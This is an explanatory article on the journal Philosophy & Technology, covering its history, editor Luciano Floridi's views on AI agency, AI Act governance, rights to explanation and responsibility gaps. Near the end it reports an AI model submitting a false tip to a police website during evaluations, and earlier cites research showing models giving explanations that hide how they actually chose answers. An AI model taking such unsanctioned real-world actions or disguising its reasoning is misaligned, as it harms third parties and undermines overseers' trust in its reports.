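# The journal Philosophy &amp; Technology and its work on AI ethics and governance

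## How the journal began, how it works and who uses it

*Philosophy & Technology* is a peer-reviewed academic journal in the philosophy of technology, the study of what technologies are, how they change human life and how people ought to design and use them. Springer has published it since 2011, in four issues a year, with the philosopher Luciano Floridi as editor-in-chief throughout. Artificial intelligence (AI) was at first one of many subjects the journal was meant to cover, but between a third and a half of its recent titles name AI. Its authors have argued over whether people have a right to an explanation when a machine makes a decision about them, who is responsible for the harm a machine causes, how the European Union should regulate AI, and whether advanced systems could wipe out humanity. Other philosophers have published short responses to many of these papers, and some of the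 original authors have then replied.

### Origins

The first issue of *Philosophy & Technology* came out in March 2011 as volume 24, number 1. According to Texas A&M University Libraries' *Philosophy & technology* record, the journal continued an older quarterly, *Knowledge, Technology & Policy*, and kept its numbering. The library's *Knowledge, technology, & policy* record says the older title ran from volume 11 in 1998 to volume 23 in December 2010 and had itself replaced *Knowledge and Policy*. The series began as *Knowledge in Society*, which a publishing consortium at Rutgers University launched in spring 1988. Reference works that date *Philosophy & Technology* to 1988 are counting from that launch, but 2011 is the better date for the philosophy journal with its present name, editor and aims.

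In its last year, the journal's predecessor devoted a double issue to Floridi's philosophy. Demir (2010), in *The fourth revolution*, introduced the issue and explained the choice of subject. Floridi contributed a paper on the philosophy of information, his programme of treating information as the basic concept for questions about knowledge, reality and ethics. Phenomenological Investigations, an online index, also lists critical papers in that year's volume, including Tony Doyle's "A critique of information ethics" and Pieter Adriaans's analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information. Floridi took over the new journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, almost at once.

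When the editors announced *Philosophy & Technology* in 2010, they welcomed good work "regardless of the tradition, school of thought or disciplinary background". The first board was similarly broad and included Albert Borgmann and Don Ihde, whose background was in phenomenology, as well as the critical theorist Andrew Feenberg, the sociologist of science Stephen Woolgar and the philosopher of mind Andy Clark. The editors wanted authors to offer constructive solutions as well as diagnose problems, and to avoid needless technicality. They intended the journal for professional bodies, research laboratories and policymakers in government, business and industry, as well as philosophy departments.

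Floridi (2011) opened the first issue with *Harmonising physis and techne*, a three-page argument that cultures grow only once some technology stands between human life and raw nature. Borgmann followed with an essay on theory, technology and actuality. Hans Peter Hahn and Jens Soentgen wrote about the neglected side of material substances, and Diane Michelfelder wrote about topics including "smart machines". Evan Selinger, Jesús Aguilar and Kyle Powys Whyte contributed a commentary, so the journal has published responses to papers since its first issue.

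In 2011 the journal published reflections on technology as a condition of human life. Fifteen years later its subjects are more specific and much more often about AI, and a good deal of the work concerns products that did not exist in 2011. The Philosophy Paperboy, a site that tracks new philosophy articles, lists 26 titles from the journal between 24 April and 12 June 2026. Half of them name AI or large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. One paper is about whether it is wrong to use an LLM without saying so, and another is about how super-persuasive AI would harm us as knowers. The journal still publishes general philosophy of technology, including a paper whose title calls for a "non-dogmatic" version of it, as well as papers on journalism and nuclear weapons.

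### What it publishes and who reviews it

Under the 2010 terms, research articles usually run to no more than 10,000 words, as do review articles, which survey recent work in an area. A commentary has at most 2,000 words and responds to something the journal has already published. The editors can also choose an accepted paper as a "target article" and invite several commentaries on it, or hold a book symposium, in which up to four critics debate the book's author, who replies last. Guest editors assemble special issues. A "focused debate" is similar but smaller, and appears within an ordinary issue.

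According to Springer's page for Philosophy & Technology, research articles go through double-blind review, in which neither the author nor the referee knows who the other is. Members of the editorial boards who submit research face the same process and do not handle their own papers. The journal publishes commentaries only by invitation, and the editor-in-chief reviews them, sometimes with the executive editors. Someone who wants to reply to a paper can ask the assistant editor.

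A commentary in the journal needs only the editor's approval, while the paper it criticizes has passed review by anonymous referees. This difference matters less for a philosophical argument than for a laboratory result, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. It matters more for who gets to publish an objection.

KB, the national library of the Netherlands, lists 51 titles in issue 38(2), from 2025. Of these, 24 (47 per cent) contain "AI", "artificial intelligence", "LLM", "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "chatbot". This count misses papers about AI whose titles use none of these terms, such as Einar Duenger Bohn's defence of the moral Turing test and Friedemann Bieber's paper on artificial colleagues.

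Thirteen of the 51 titles, about a quarter, contain "commentary", "reply" or "response". One of these, Joseph Kuzma's "critical response" to claims of artificial intuition, may be an ordinary article. Natalia Fernández-Jimeno's paper on the value of technologies has none of these words in its title, but the title of Benjamin Steyn's reply identifies it as a commentary. Counting Fernández-Jimeno's paper instead of Kuzma's still gives 13. The next issue, 38(3), was smaller and less dominated by AI. KB lists 33 titles in it, of which 11 name AI under the same rule.

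Some exchanges appear in full within a single issue. In 38(2), Michele Loi examined how EU law deals with systemic risk, meaning the risk of wide harm to society from very large platforms or the most capable AI models. Manuel Wörsdörfer commented, and Loi responded. Other exchanges take longer and cross between journals. In 2024, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *Ethics and Information Technology* that ChatGPT is "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech produced without regard for truth. Jimmy Alfonso Licon replied in 38(2) that this is partly because people are bullshitters, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater answered him in *Philosophy & Technology* in May 2026. Commentators also address narrower proposals. Mollema's *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics* responds to Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues's argument in the journal that a person writing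 with AI is an author in the way a skilled curator is.

### The editor's own essays

Under Springer's procedures, Floridi, as editor-in-chief, does not publish original research articles in the journal. He does publish essays there, which the early issues labelled "Editor Letter". Open Commons of Phenomenology's *Luciano Floridi* page lists 19 pieces in 19 issues between 2011 and 2018. Counting the opening editorial and the further pieces on sdvig press' *Luciano Floridi* page, he published in at least 24 of the 32 issues in those years, including every issue of 2013 and 2017.

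An editor who writes in three issues out of four can steer the journal. His essays show would-be contributors which questions he thinks important and give them a vocabulary to use, and they do not go through the double-blind review required of other people's research. Since he also reviews the commentaries, he has a say in who may reply to whom. The citation record is consistent with this influence but does not prove it. By early 2024, Floridi had 760 of the journal's roughly 5,400 citations, about 14 per cent, according to Exaly, an aggregator whose counts are rough. The next most cited authors had 169 each. Some of that gap must come from the number of pieces he has written, and some from his essays being short, topical and useful to cite.

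The rule against original research partly addresses the concern. It stops the editor from giving his own findings the standing of refereed work in a journal he controls, and readers can tell from the "Editor Letter" label what kind of text follows. But the rule does not limit his influence over the agenda, and the boundary between essay and research is not always clear. In issue 38(3), *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) puts forward a new formal claim about what AI systems can achieve, which most people would consider closer to research than to editorial comment. Floridi's piece in the previous issue proposed a new academic discipline, "content studies".

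The concern was probably more justified in 2013 than it is now, if only because the journal has grown. Floridi wrote one of the 51 titles in issue 38(2) and one of the 33 in 38(3). The others include work on animal privacy, Islamic charitable endowments as a model for data, and avatars of the dead in palliative care, and do not appear to follow one man's programme. He also shares the editing more widely than before. A 2024 copy of Springer's *Editors* page lists eleven associate editors covering ten fields, with two for the philosophy of technology and one, David Watson, for AI, data science and machine learning. All seven members of the first executive board have moved to the larger editorial board.

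Floridi remains editor-in-chief in 2026. He received his doctorate from Warwick in 1990 and became editor in 2010, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Luciano Floridi* profile, while he was at Oxford and Hertfordshire. The University of Illinois Press describes him as founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center and a professor at Bologna. He has also advised public bodies, including the European Commission as a member of its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines.

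### Output, citations and readers

According to Springer, downloads of the journal rose from 909,960 in 2023 to 1.1 million in 2024 (Philosophy & Technology, version from a year ago) and 1.5 million in 2025 (Philosophy & Technology, 2026 version). Across the three versions of Springer's page, the median time from submission to first decision went from 14 days to 9 and then 11. Springer also says that peer review takes three months on average, so the editors must make the first decision on a large share of submissions before any referee reads them.

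The journal also publishes more than it used to. *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment* lists the reply to Licon, which appeared on 11 May, as article 98 of the 2026 volume. Scopus counted 309 documents in the journal from 2021 to 2024, or about 77 a year, although it leaves out editorials and some other short items.

Scopus uses those documents to calculate CiteScore, the average number of citations that a journal's papers from a four-year period receive within that period. MOST Wiedzy, a Polish research portal, lists the journal's score as 0.3 in 2012, 2.9 in 2018 and 10.4 in 2023. In 2024 it reached 11.4, the highest of 854 titles in the philosophy category. The next two titles, the *International Journal of Social Robotics* and *AI and Society*, are not philosophy journals in the ordinary sense. Papers on AI can draw citations from computer scientists, lawyers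 and doctors, who publish a great deal and cite heavily, whereas papers on metaphysics are cited mostly by other metaphysicians. A second Scopus measure, SNIP, corrects for how much each field cites. *Philosophy & Technology* also did well on that measure, scoring 3.14, but it was behind *Noûs* at 3.51 and *Ethics* at 4.78.

The journal publishes for the policy-makers mentioned in its 2010 announcement, though it is harder to say whether it reaches them. Floridi's editor's letter on the EU's approach to AI appeared in June 2021, about six weeks after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Loi's paper on systemic risk deals with the wording of EU law, and in issue 38(3) Maciej Zając argued against relying on a global ban to keep autonomous weapons from tyrants and terrorists. Alexander Blanchard, an associate editor who handles papers on ethics and policy,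 works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

None of this shows that officials read the results. Springer's total doesn't distinguish a ministry's downloads from a student's, and CiteScore counts citations in scholarly publications, not in statutes, consultations or impact assessments. An official document that cites a particular paper and uses its argument would be better evidence. Even then, one would have to set aside Floridi's direct contributions. If a passage in the EU's 2019 guidelines resembles one of his essays, the more likely explanation is that he was a member of the group that wrote them.

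## The editor's account of AI and how to govern it

Floridi's essays in the journal explain what AI is, how far people can rely on it, and how governments and companies should handle it. They start from a tool in his philosophy of information, the level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features someone uses to describe a system. Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, illustrates it with a vending machine. The engineers know exactly what happens inside, while a customer knows only the interface. If two sets of parts work against each other, the engineers will find a contradiction in the design, but the customer will find only that no can has come out. Both descriptions are correct at their own level of abstraction.

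Floridi does not think this makes truth a matter of taste, because people choose which features to observe but then have to find out how those features behave. Some levels are also more useful than others for a given purpose. He writes that Newtonian physics applies to every football match, but that the World Cup and Wimbledon are no different at that level.

### Agency without intelligence

In 2004 Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed defining an agent relative to a level of abstraction. As *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains, an agent must be interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can operate without direct outside control) and adaptable (it can learn from past interactions). The definition doesn't require goals, consciousness or understanding.

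One of Floridi and Sanders's examples was a machine made of matchboxes and beads that plays noughts and crosses. Someone who watches it over many games will see it improve, and at that level it is an agent. But if they open the boxes and learn the rule for adding and removing beads, they will see a fixed procedure. At that level the machine isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applied this idea to ChatGPT just over three months after its release. He argued that LLMs work statistically on the form of text, not its meaning, yet produce results that people get by understanding what they read. ChatGPT's makers had also used reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. ChatGPT can therefore improve, unlike a sea wave, which makes a difference to the world but cannot learn to make a better one.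 Floridi concluded that ChatGPT was a new kind of agent, and that its makers had separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent.

He has kept this view even though AI systems have changed a great deal. In 2025 he restated it in the journal as part of his thesis that agency is "multiply realisable", meaning that very different kinds of thing can have it. According to Montanucci's *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi* (2026), Floridi uses the same three criteria in his recent book and says that AI lacks intentionality, consciousness and the capacity to set its own purposes. In *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), an interview that the Brazilian site Combate Racismo Ambiental republished in December, he calls the change brought by AI surprising but still objects to the word "intelligence".

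The three criteria support only half of the thesis. They do not require understanding or rule it out, and people meet them too. Floridi therefore needs a separate argument for "without intelligence", and in 2023 he relied partly on mistakes by LLMs. The models struggled with simple mathematics, and ChatGPT failed when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. That evidence is now out of date, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

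### Whether success is intelligence

The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig have argued that people will come to see today's leading language models as the first real examples of artificial general intelligence. They point out that these models deal with many topics and tasks, work in many languages, and process images and sound as well as text. On this view, a system that succeeds at enough hard and varied tasks is intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. People judge one another's intelligence in much the same way, without examining each other's brains.

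Floridi answered this kind of argument in a 2025 conversation published by Public Seminar. He said that a person and a dishwasher can both produce clean dishes, and a visitor who sees only the result can't tell which process produced it. He also imagined an AI system assembling a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *The School of Athens* on a transparent screen. Someone watching sees the picture emerge and assumes that the system understands it, but the pieces are all white on the system's side, and it is only matching shapes. Floridi sided with the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding the language.

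The dishwasher example shows that success doesn't prove understanding. It is less effective against someone who defines intelligence by success, because a dishwasher does clean dishes. The machine qualifies as intelligent if the word describes only a result, as "clean" does, but not if it describes how the result was achieved, as "scrubbed by hand" does.

Researchers can test the jigsaw example's claim that the system never forms anything like the picture. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The model built something like the picture from the moves alone. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

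Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, make an argument that could hold despite such findings. They say that LLMs have no direct access to the world and exploit content that people have already given meaning through experience and shared practices. Evidence also bears on this claim about where a model's abilities come from. Developers now also train models on the results of the models' own actions, for example by running the code a model writes to see whether it works. The more a system learns in this way, the harder it is to attribute everything it can do to meaning supplied by people.

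Even if researchers agreed on how a model works and where its abilities come from, they could still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Chai and Railton (2026) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people commonly take "machine intelligence" to mean problem-solving at a human level, and by that standard the leading systems have a strong claim to the term. Floridi reserves the word for something closer to understanding. He is entitled to, but his own method makes it hard for him to insist that others do the same, because he judges agency by what an observer can see at a chosen level of abstraction but intelligence by the process behind the results. An examiner marking anonymous exam scripts also works at a level of abstraction, and could properly call the best candidate intelligent without knowing whether it was a machine.

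The word "agent" is disputed too. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, a 2023 reply to Floridi's essay, Maud van Lier rejects the view that LLMs have no intelligence, but doubts that they are agents in the sense used by philosophers of action, for whom an agent is something that things can be "up to". Floridi's looser sense is more useful for regulation, because a system can refuse someone a loan whether or not anything is up to it. In the abstract of a Moritz College of Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi suggests that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are and what their presence demands.

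### Certainty and scope

In his 2025 essay on certainty and scope, Floridi compares the reliability of older symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and can prove its results correct within a narrow domain, with that of generative AI, which handles almost any text or image but offers only statistical assurances. He conjectures that no system can have the advantages of both.

He defines the certainty of a system M as

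C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)]

where f(x) is the system's output for an input x and Spec(x) is the correct output. The term "sup" picks out the worst case, the input on which the system is most likely to be wrong. This is a severe standard. A system that answers a million questions correctly and always gets one other question wrong has a certainty of 0.

Scope is defined as

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

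where I is the set of possible inputs, O is the set of possible outputs and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. The conjecture is that for every "sufficiently expressive" system

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

where k is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for all systems. If this were true, a system with perfect certainty could have a scope of at most k, and any system with a wider scope would sometimes make mistakes, however well its engineers designed it.

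After Alberto Messina pointed out errors in the published formula, Floridi corrected it and invited others to prove or refute it. Generoso Immediato, who has worked on driverless transport systems, first objected that the formula was unusable, because no general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity and engineers therefore cannot measure a real system against the limit. For this reason, Immediato said in *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025) that nobody could prove or disprove the conjecture, but then disproved it a few months later in *No Universal Hyperbola* (2025).

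The disproof has two parts, because there are two versions of Kolmogorov complexity and Floridi had not said which he meant. In the "prefix-free" version, every description takes at least one bit, so the scope of any system is at least 2. If a system is right at least half the time on its hardest input, its certainty times its scope is then at least 1, which is more than k. For the "plain" version, Immediato takes an arbitrarily complex finite set of outputs and a system, such as a large enough lookup table, that gives the correct output for every input. The system's certainty is 1 and its scope can be arbitrarily large, so no value of k will work.

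Floridi could reply that a lookup table is not "sufficiently expressive". Immediato anticipates this and argues that a definition strict enough to exclude lookup tables would also exclude the finite, rule-based systems that motivated the conjecture. Another problem is that, by Floridi's measure, a chatbot that accepts any text has a small input scope, although he gives GPT-4 as an example of a system with a very large one. This is because a very short program can list every possible string of text up to a given length, so the set of those strings has low complexity.

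The formula is false, but the informal idea behind it may still be right. Floridi suspected that the trade-off was an empirical regularity, not a theorem. He cites several well-known results to support it, but they establish less than he needs. Rice's theorem, for example, rules out a general method for verifying arbitrary programs, but engineers can still verify particular programs they have designed to be verifiable.

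The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a useful test of the informal idea. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude has very broad abilities and isn't guaranteed to be right. But the proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

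This does not contradict the conjecture. C(M) measures how a system does on its worst input, and one correct proof is no evidence about that. Treating Claude and Lean as a single system does not produce a counterexample either. If the system's task is to prove every true statement that people give it, it will fail on some and have a certainty close to 0. If it may answer "no proof found", it can avoid ever presenting a false proof, but that assurance comes from Lean, which accepts only a formal language. Floridi had recommended this sort of design, with a small verified core inside a larger, fallible system with broad scope. His example of a system with high certainty and low scope was Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

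The proof does count against his claim that formal guarantees are available only to systems of limited power. Lean cannot handle photographs or conversation, but mathematicians can use it to state a very wide range of mathematics, and its guarantee now covers a result they had failed to prove for 167 years. This was possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The same approach should work wherever people can define a correct answer exactly and test for it easily. It won't work for the summary of *The Divine Comedy* that Floridi requested from ChatGPT in 2023, because no program can certify that a summary is fair to Dante.

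Many decisions that concern regulators are more like the summary than the proof. Floridi advises regulators to set a level of risk that they can measure and manage, rather than demand that a self-driving car never have an accident. He says developers should provide fallbacks, insurance and regular audits. This advice is sensible, and it holds even though the formula fails, because it depends only on nobody having yet built a broad system that makes no mistakes.

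### Hard and soft ethics

Floridi gives the job of deciding which risks are acceptable partly to the law and partly to ethics. In *Soft ethics and the governance of the digital*, Floridi (2018) argued that how people design the digital environment they now live in matters more than the pace of innovation. He used "hard ethics" to mean moral argument that helps to make or change the law, and one of his examples is the campaign against South Africa's apartheid legislation. Soft ethics is about what people and organisations ought to do beyond what the law requires. For example, if a company could lawfully replace its telephone helpline with a chatbot, keeping some staff for callers who cannot manage with the chatbot would be a matter of soft ethics.

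Floridi compares the law to the rules of a game, which determine which moves are allowed but not which are good. Soft ethics can also encourage a company to do more with AI. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of one of Floridi's books, describes the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's interest in this point. Floridi worries that fear and ignorance will lead people to underuse a technology and miss its benefits, and Pagallo reads soft ethics as Floridi's main remedy.

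An obvious objection to soft ethics is that it lets companies choose their own duties. A company can adopt the principles that demand the least of it, publicise them, and tell legislators that no new law is necessary. Ben Wagner made a version of this criticism in a 2018 essay on ethics as an escape from regulation. Floridi accepts that such abuses happen. In a 2019 essay in the journal, he named several, including "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles to fit what it already does, and "ethics lobbying", in which it uses ethics to delay or weaken legislation.

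He replies that soft ethics presupposes adequate law, and that where the law is bad or missing, the right response is hard ethics rather than a voluntary code. He went further in "The End of an Era", a 2021 essay in the journal, concluding that self-regulation by the digital industry had been worth trying but had not worked, and that legislation had to take over. He had some experience of self-regulation, as a member of an AI ethics council that Google announced in 2019 and dissolved little more than a week later.

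The reply answers the charge that soft ethics is meant to replace law, but it leaves open who decides whether the law is adequate, and companies have an interest in saying that it is. In his 2023 essay on ChatGPT, Floridi mentions contractors in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour for labelling harmful content and could not get adequate mental health support. If the law allowed this, a company could describe better pay and counselling as soft ethics and take credit for its generosity. On Floridi's account, it would be more accurate to say the law had not adequately protected the contractors and needed to change.

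### The AI Act and its timetable

The EU's AI Act is the main example of the hard law that Floridi wanted, and he welcomed the proposal for it in his editor's letter of June 2021. The Act's definition of an AI system is close to his idea of an agent. The system operates with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and produces outputs that can influence its environment. The definition doesn't mention understanding. But unlike Floridi and Sanders's definition, it mentions objectives and makes adaptiveness optional. It also closely follows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Floridi's influence.

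The Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. It permits high-risk uses, such as AI for hiring or credit scoring, subject to requirements that include risk management, good data, documentation and human oversight. It requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and imposes few or no duties on most other uses. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and add duties for the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

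The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which had been due in August 2026, and added a ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the ban on social scoring |
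| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

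The postponement is difficult to fit into the idea of soft ethics. EU legislators have decided that an employer who screens job applicants with a high-risk AI system should assign competent people to oversee it, but the Act won't require this until December 2027. An employer who does it now is going beyond the Act, which resembles soft ethics, but soft ethics assumes that existing law is adequate, and legislators passed these rules because they thought it was not. Data protection and discrimination law will give applicants some protection in the meantime. Where that protection falls short, Floridi's distinction supports pressing for an earlier deadline, since applicants to less careful employers don't benefit from what more careful employers do.

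## What the law should require when machines decide

Authors in *Philosophy & Technology* have disagreed over how much an organisation should have to explain when it uses AI to make decisions, who should answer for any harm, and how precisely the law should name the risks and systems it covers.

### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses to lend Maria €10,000 after assessing her application with an opaque system, one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Many people think the bank owes Maria an explanation and should not use the system if it cannot give one. A UK House of Lords committee took roughly this view in 2018. It wanted any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life to provide a "full and satisfactory explanation", even if this delayed the use of deep neural networks, which learn their own methods from data.

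Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected that this is a double standard, because people can't explain their decisions that fully either. A human loan officer could tell Maria that her debts are too high for her income, and believe it, without knowing the real reason for the decision. The paper quotes a researcher who says that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, and that a well-dressed applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one. Professional training doesn't remove the problem, since a review cited in the paper found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly.

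They support a right to explanation, but think many proposals would require the wrong kind. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which people explain an action by the beliefs and desires behind it, without describing what the neurons were doing. An explanation of why the bank refused Maria's loan should be at a similar level. The bank could list the factors that counted most for and against her, or tell her what would have changed the result, for example that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been €3,000 lower. Its engineers could estimate this by feeding the system slightly altered applications, without understanding how the system works internally.

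Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that machines and people are opaque in different ways, even if they are equally opaque. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect from one another. AI systems change quickly and differ widely in their data and goals. Hill mentions the fear that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips, but the argument also applies to ordinary discrimination. A prejudiced loan officer usually discriminates in familiar ways, whereas a machine may discriminate in new ones. Maria's score might have dropped because she applied at night from a cheap phone, a combination common among recent immigrants. The bank could give her four true reasons for the refusal without ever discovering this one.

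Hill also warns that a system may give plausible reasons that disguise how it reached its decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this with language models in 2023. They gave the models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. Zerilli and colleagues say people also give reasons that disguise how they decided, so the finding is evidence for both sides.

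Zerilli and colleagues say that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever makes the decision. Hill says that people whose hidden processes were as varied and changeable as those of AI would deserve the same distrust, so stricter demands on AI are not a double standard. Both therefore want a single standard, but they disagree about whether AI is riskier by that standard. That depends on the system. A simple credit model that a bank has used unchanged for ten years may be more predictable than a new loan officer, and the bank can test it on 100,000 invented applications that differ in one detail. A language model that its maker updates every few months is closer to what Hill describes. Testing also finds only the patterns that someone thinks to test for, so it could still miss new kinds of discrimination.

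Maria couldn't detect such a pattern from a letter about her own application, however detailed, because detecting one requires comparing thousands of decisions. Hill's argument therefore supports giving regulators access to the system more than it supports giving applicants longer explanations.

Philosophers also disagree about whether applicants have a right to any explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in "No right to an explanation" that in most cases applicants don't. Thomas Grote's "A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation", which the journal published in 2025, argues for a modest right. Even a modest right could be very useful to Maria if it let her see which information counted against her and challenge it. The bank might have relied on a debt she had repaid or one that belonged to somebody else, and she could find that mistake without understanding a neural network. The US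 Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that about one in five consumers had an error on a credit report that an agency corrected after they disputed it.

EU law already gives her something similar. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision, ask for a person to review it, and contest it. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a non-binding recital, but the courts have since made the right more definite. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as an account of how the person's data led to the result that is sufficient for them to check and contest it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said handing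 over a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. Zerilli and colleagues had recommended this kind of explanation, among others.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring but does not apply where the GDPR already provides such a right, as the legal blog post *Right to explanation* points out.

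Neither law gives Maria the same right if a loan officer refuses her without using a machine. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act does, because its duty to give reasons applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Companies comply by listing their reasons, generally no more than four according to *Towards algorithm auditing*. EU legislators who accepted the argument of Zerilli and colleagues could extend the right to cover decisions made by people. They could also require banks to let regulators test a credit model before its first use and after each major update, if they accepted Hill's argument.

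*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues instead that organisations should not let AI largely replace decision-making and leave people only to check the output, but that they can use opaque systems in other roles if someone can still explain the decision. A loan officer who uses AI to find missing documents and then assesses Maria's income and debts can explain the refusal, while one who accepts whatever the system recommends can explain little beyond the system's score.

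### Who answers for the harm

A person may learn from an explanation what went wrong without learning whose fault it was. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible in the usual way. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, and the makers of such a machine can't fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines or stop holding people responsible for what the machines do.

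Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Many people contribute, and none of them can predict or control the result |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | Opaque systems, trade secrecy and long chains of decisions |
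| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | Discretion moves from case workers to programmers, data analysts and private contractors |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Unclear professional roles, poor training and pressure from superiors |

Several of these causes have little to do with machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on welfare systems in some US states, where private contractors could not or would not explain their software's mistakes. A law about opaque algorithms would not help much if the contractor understood the software but refused to discuss it.

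Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. "Tracking" means that the people and machines together respond to the reasons that matter, such as the safety of pedestrians as well as the driver's wish to arrive on time. "Tracing" means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, recognises their own responsibility for it and can act on that responsibility. This person need not be able to explain every output. A military commander who uses a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable is to blame if it unlawfully kills civilians.

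Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" also appeared in the journal in 2021. Tigard argues that people's ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with AI. Where blame makes no sense, people can still demand answers or insist that someone correct the problem. Tigard and his opponents agree that responsibility takes several forms, but he sees these as alternatives, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think each form serves a purpose the others can't fully serve.

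A pedestrian injured by an automated car might receive compensation and a full explanation, and still want to know who was at fault. Tigard's view is persuasive if everyone took reasonable care, because blaming someone would then only create a scapegoat. It is less persuasive if the company divided the work so that no employee knew enough to be at fault.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. None of these philosophers was writing about the incident, but it can serve as an illustration. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits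 a false tip* (2026).

Whether anyone was culpable depends on what they could have foreseen. Someone could be at fault for giving the model internet access without adequate safeguards, even if no one intended the tip. There may also be a gap in moral accountability, because Anthropic can describe what the model did more easily than it can explain why. Public accountability would have mattered more if a detective had questioned someone because of the tip. The police would then have owed the public an explanation and relied on a private company for part of it. The two-month delay is the best evidence of a gap in active responsibility, since preventing harm includes noticing quickly when something has gone wrong. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

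Tigard could reply that responsibility worked as it should. The police knew which company to criticise, and the company investigated, published its findings and changed its practice. But this happened only after Anthropic connected the tip to its model. If it hadn't, the police might never have known there was anyone to criticise.

Isaac Taylor's "Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence" (2024) considers whether a group can be responsible when no individual in it is. This is easiest to accept for an organisation like Anthropic, which has procedures for making decisions and can change them. It is harder when one company makes a model, another builds an agent with it and a customer sets the agent a task, because the three may never have decided anything together. Taylor's reply to a commentary by Wood is titled "Responsibility for What?", a useful question to ask about Philadelphia.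 It is possible that nobody was to blame for the content of the tip, but that the company was responsible for giving the model access to the website and for taking so long to notice.

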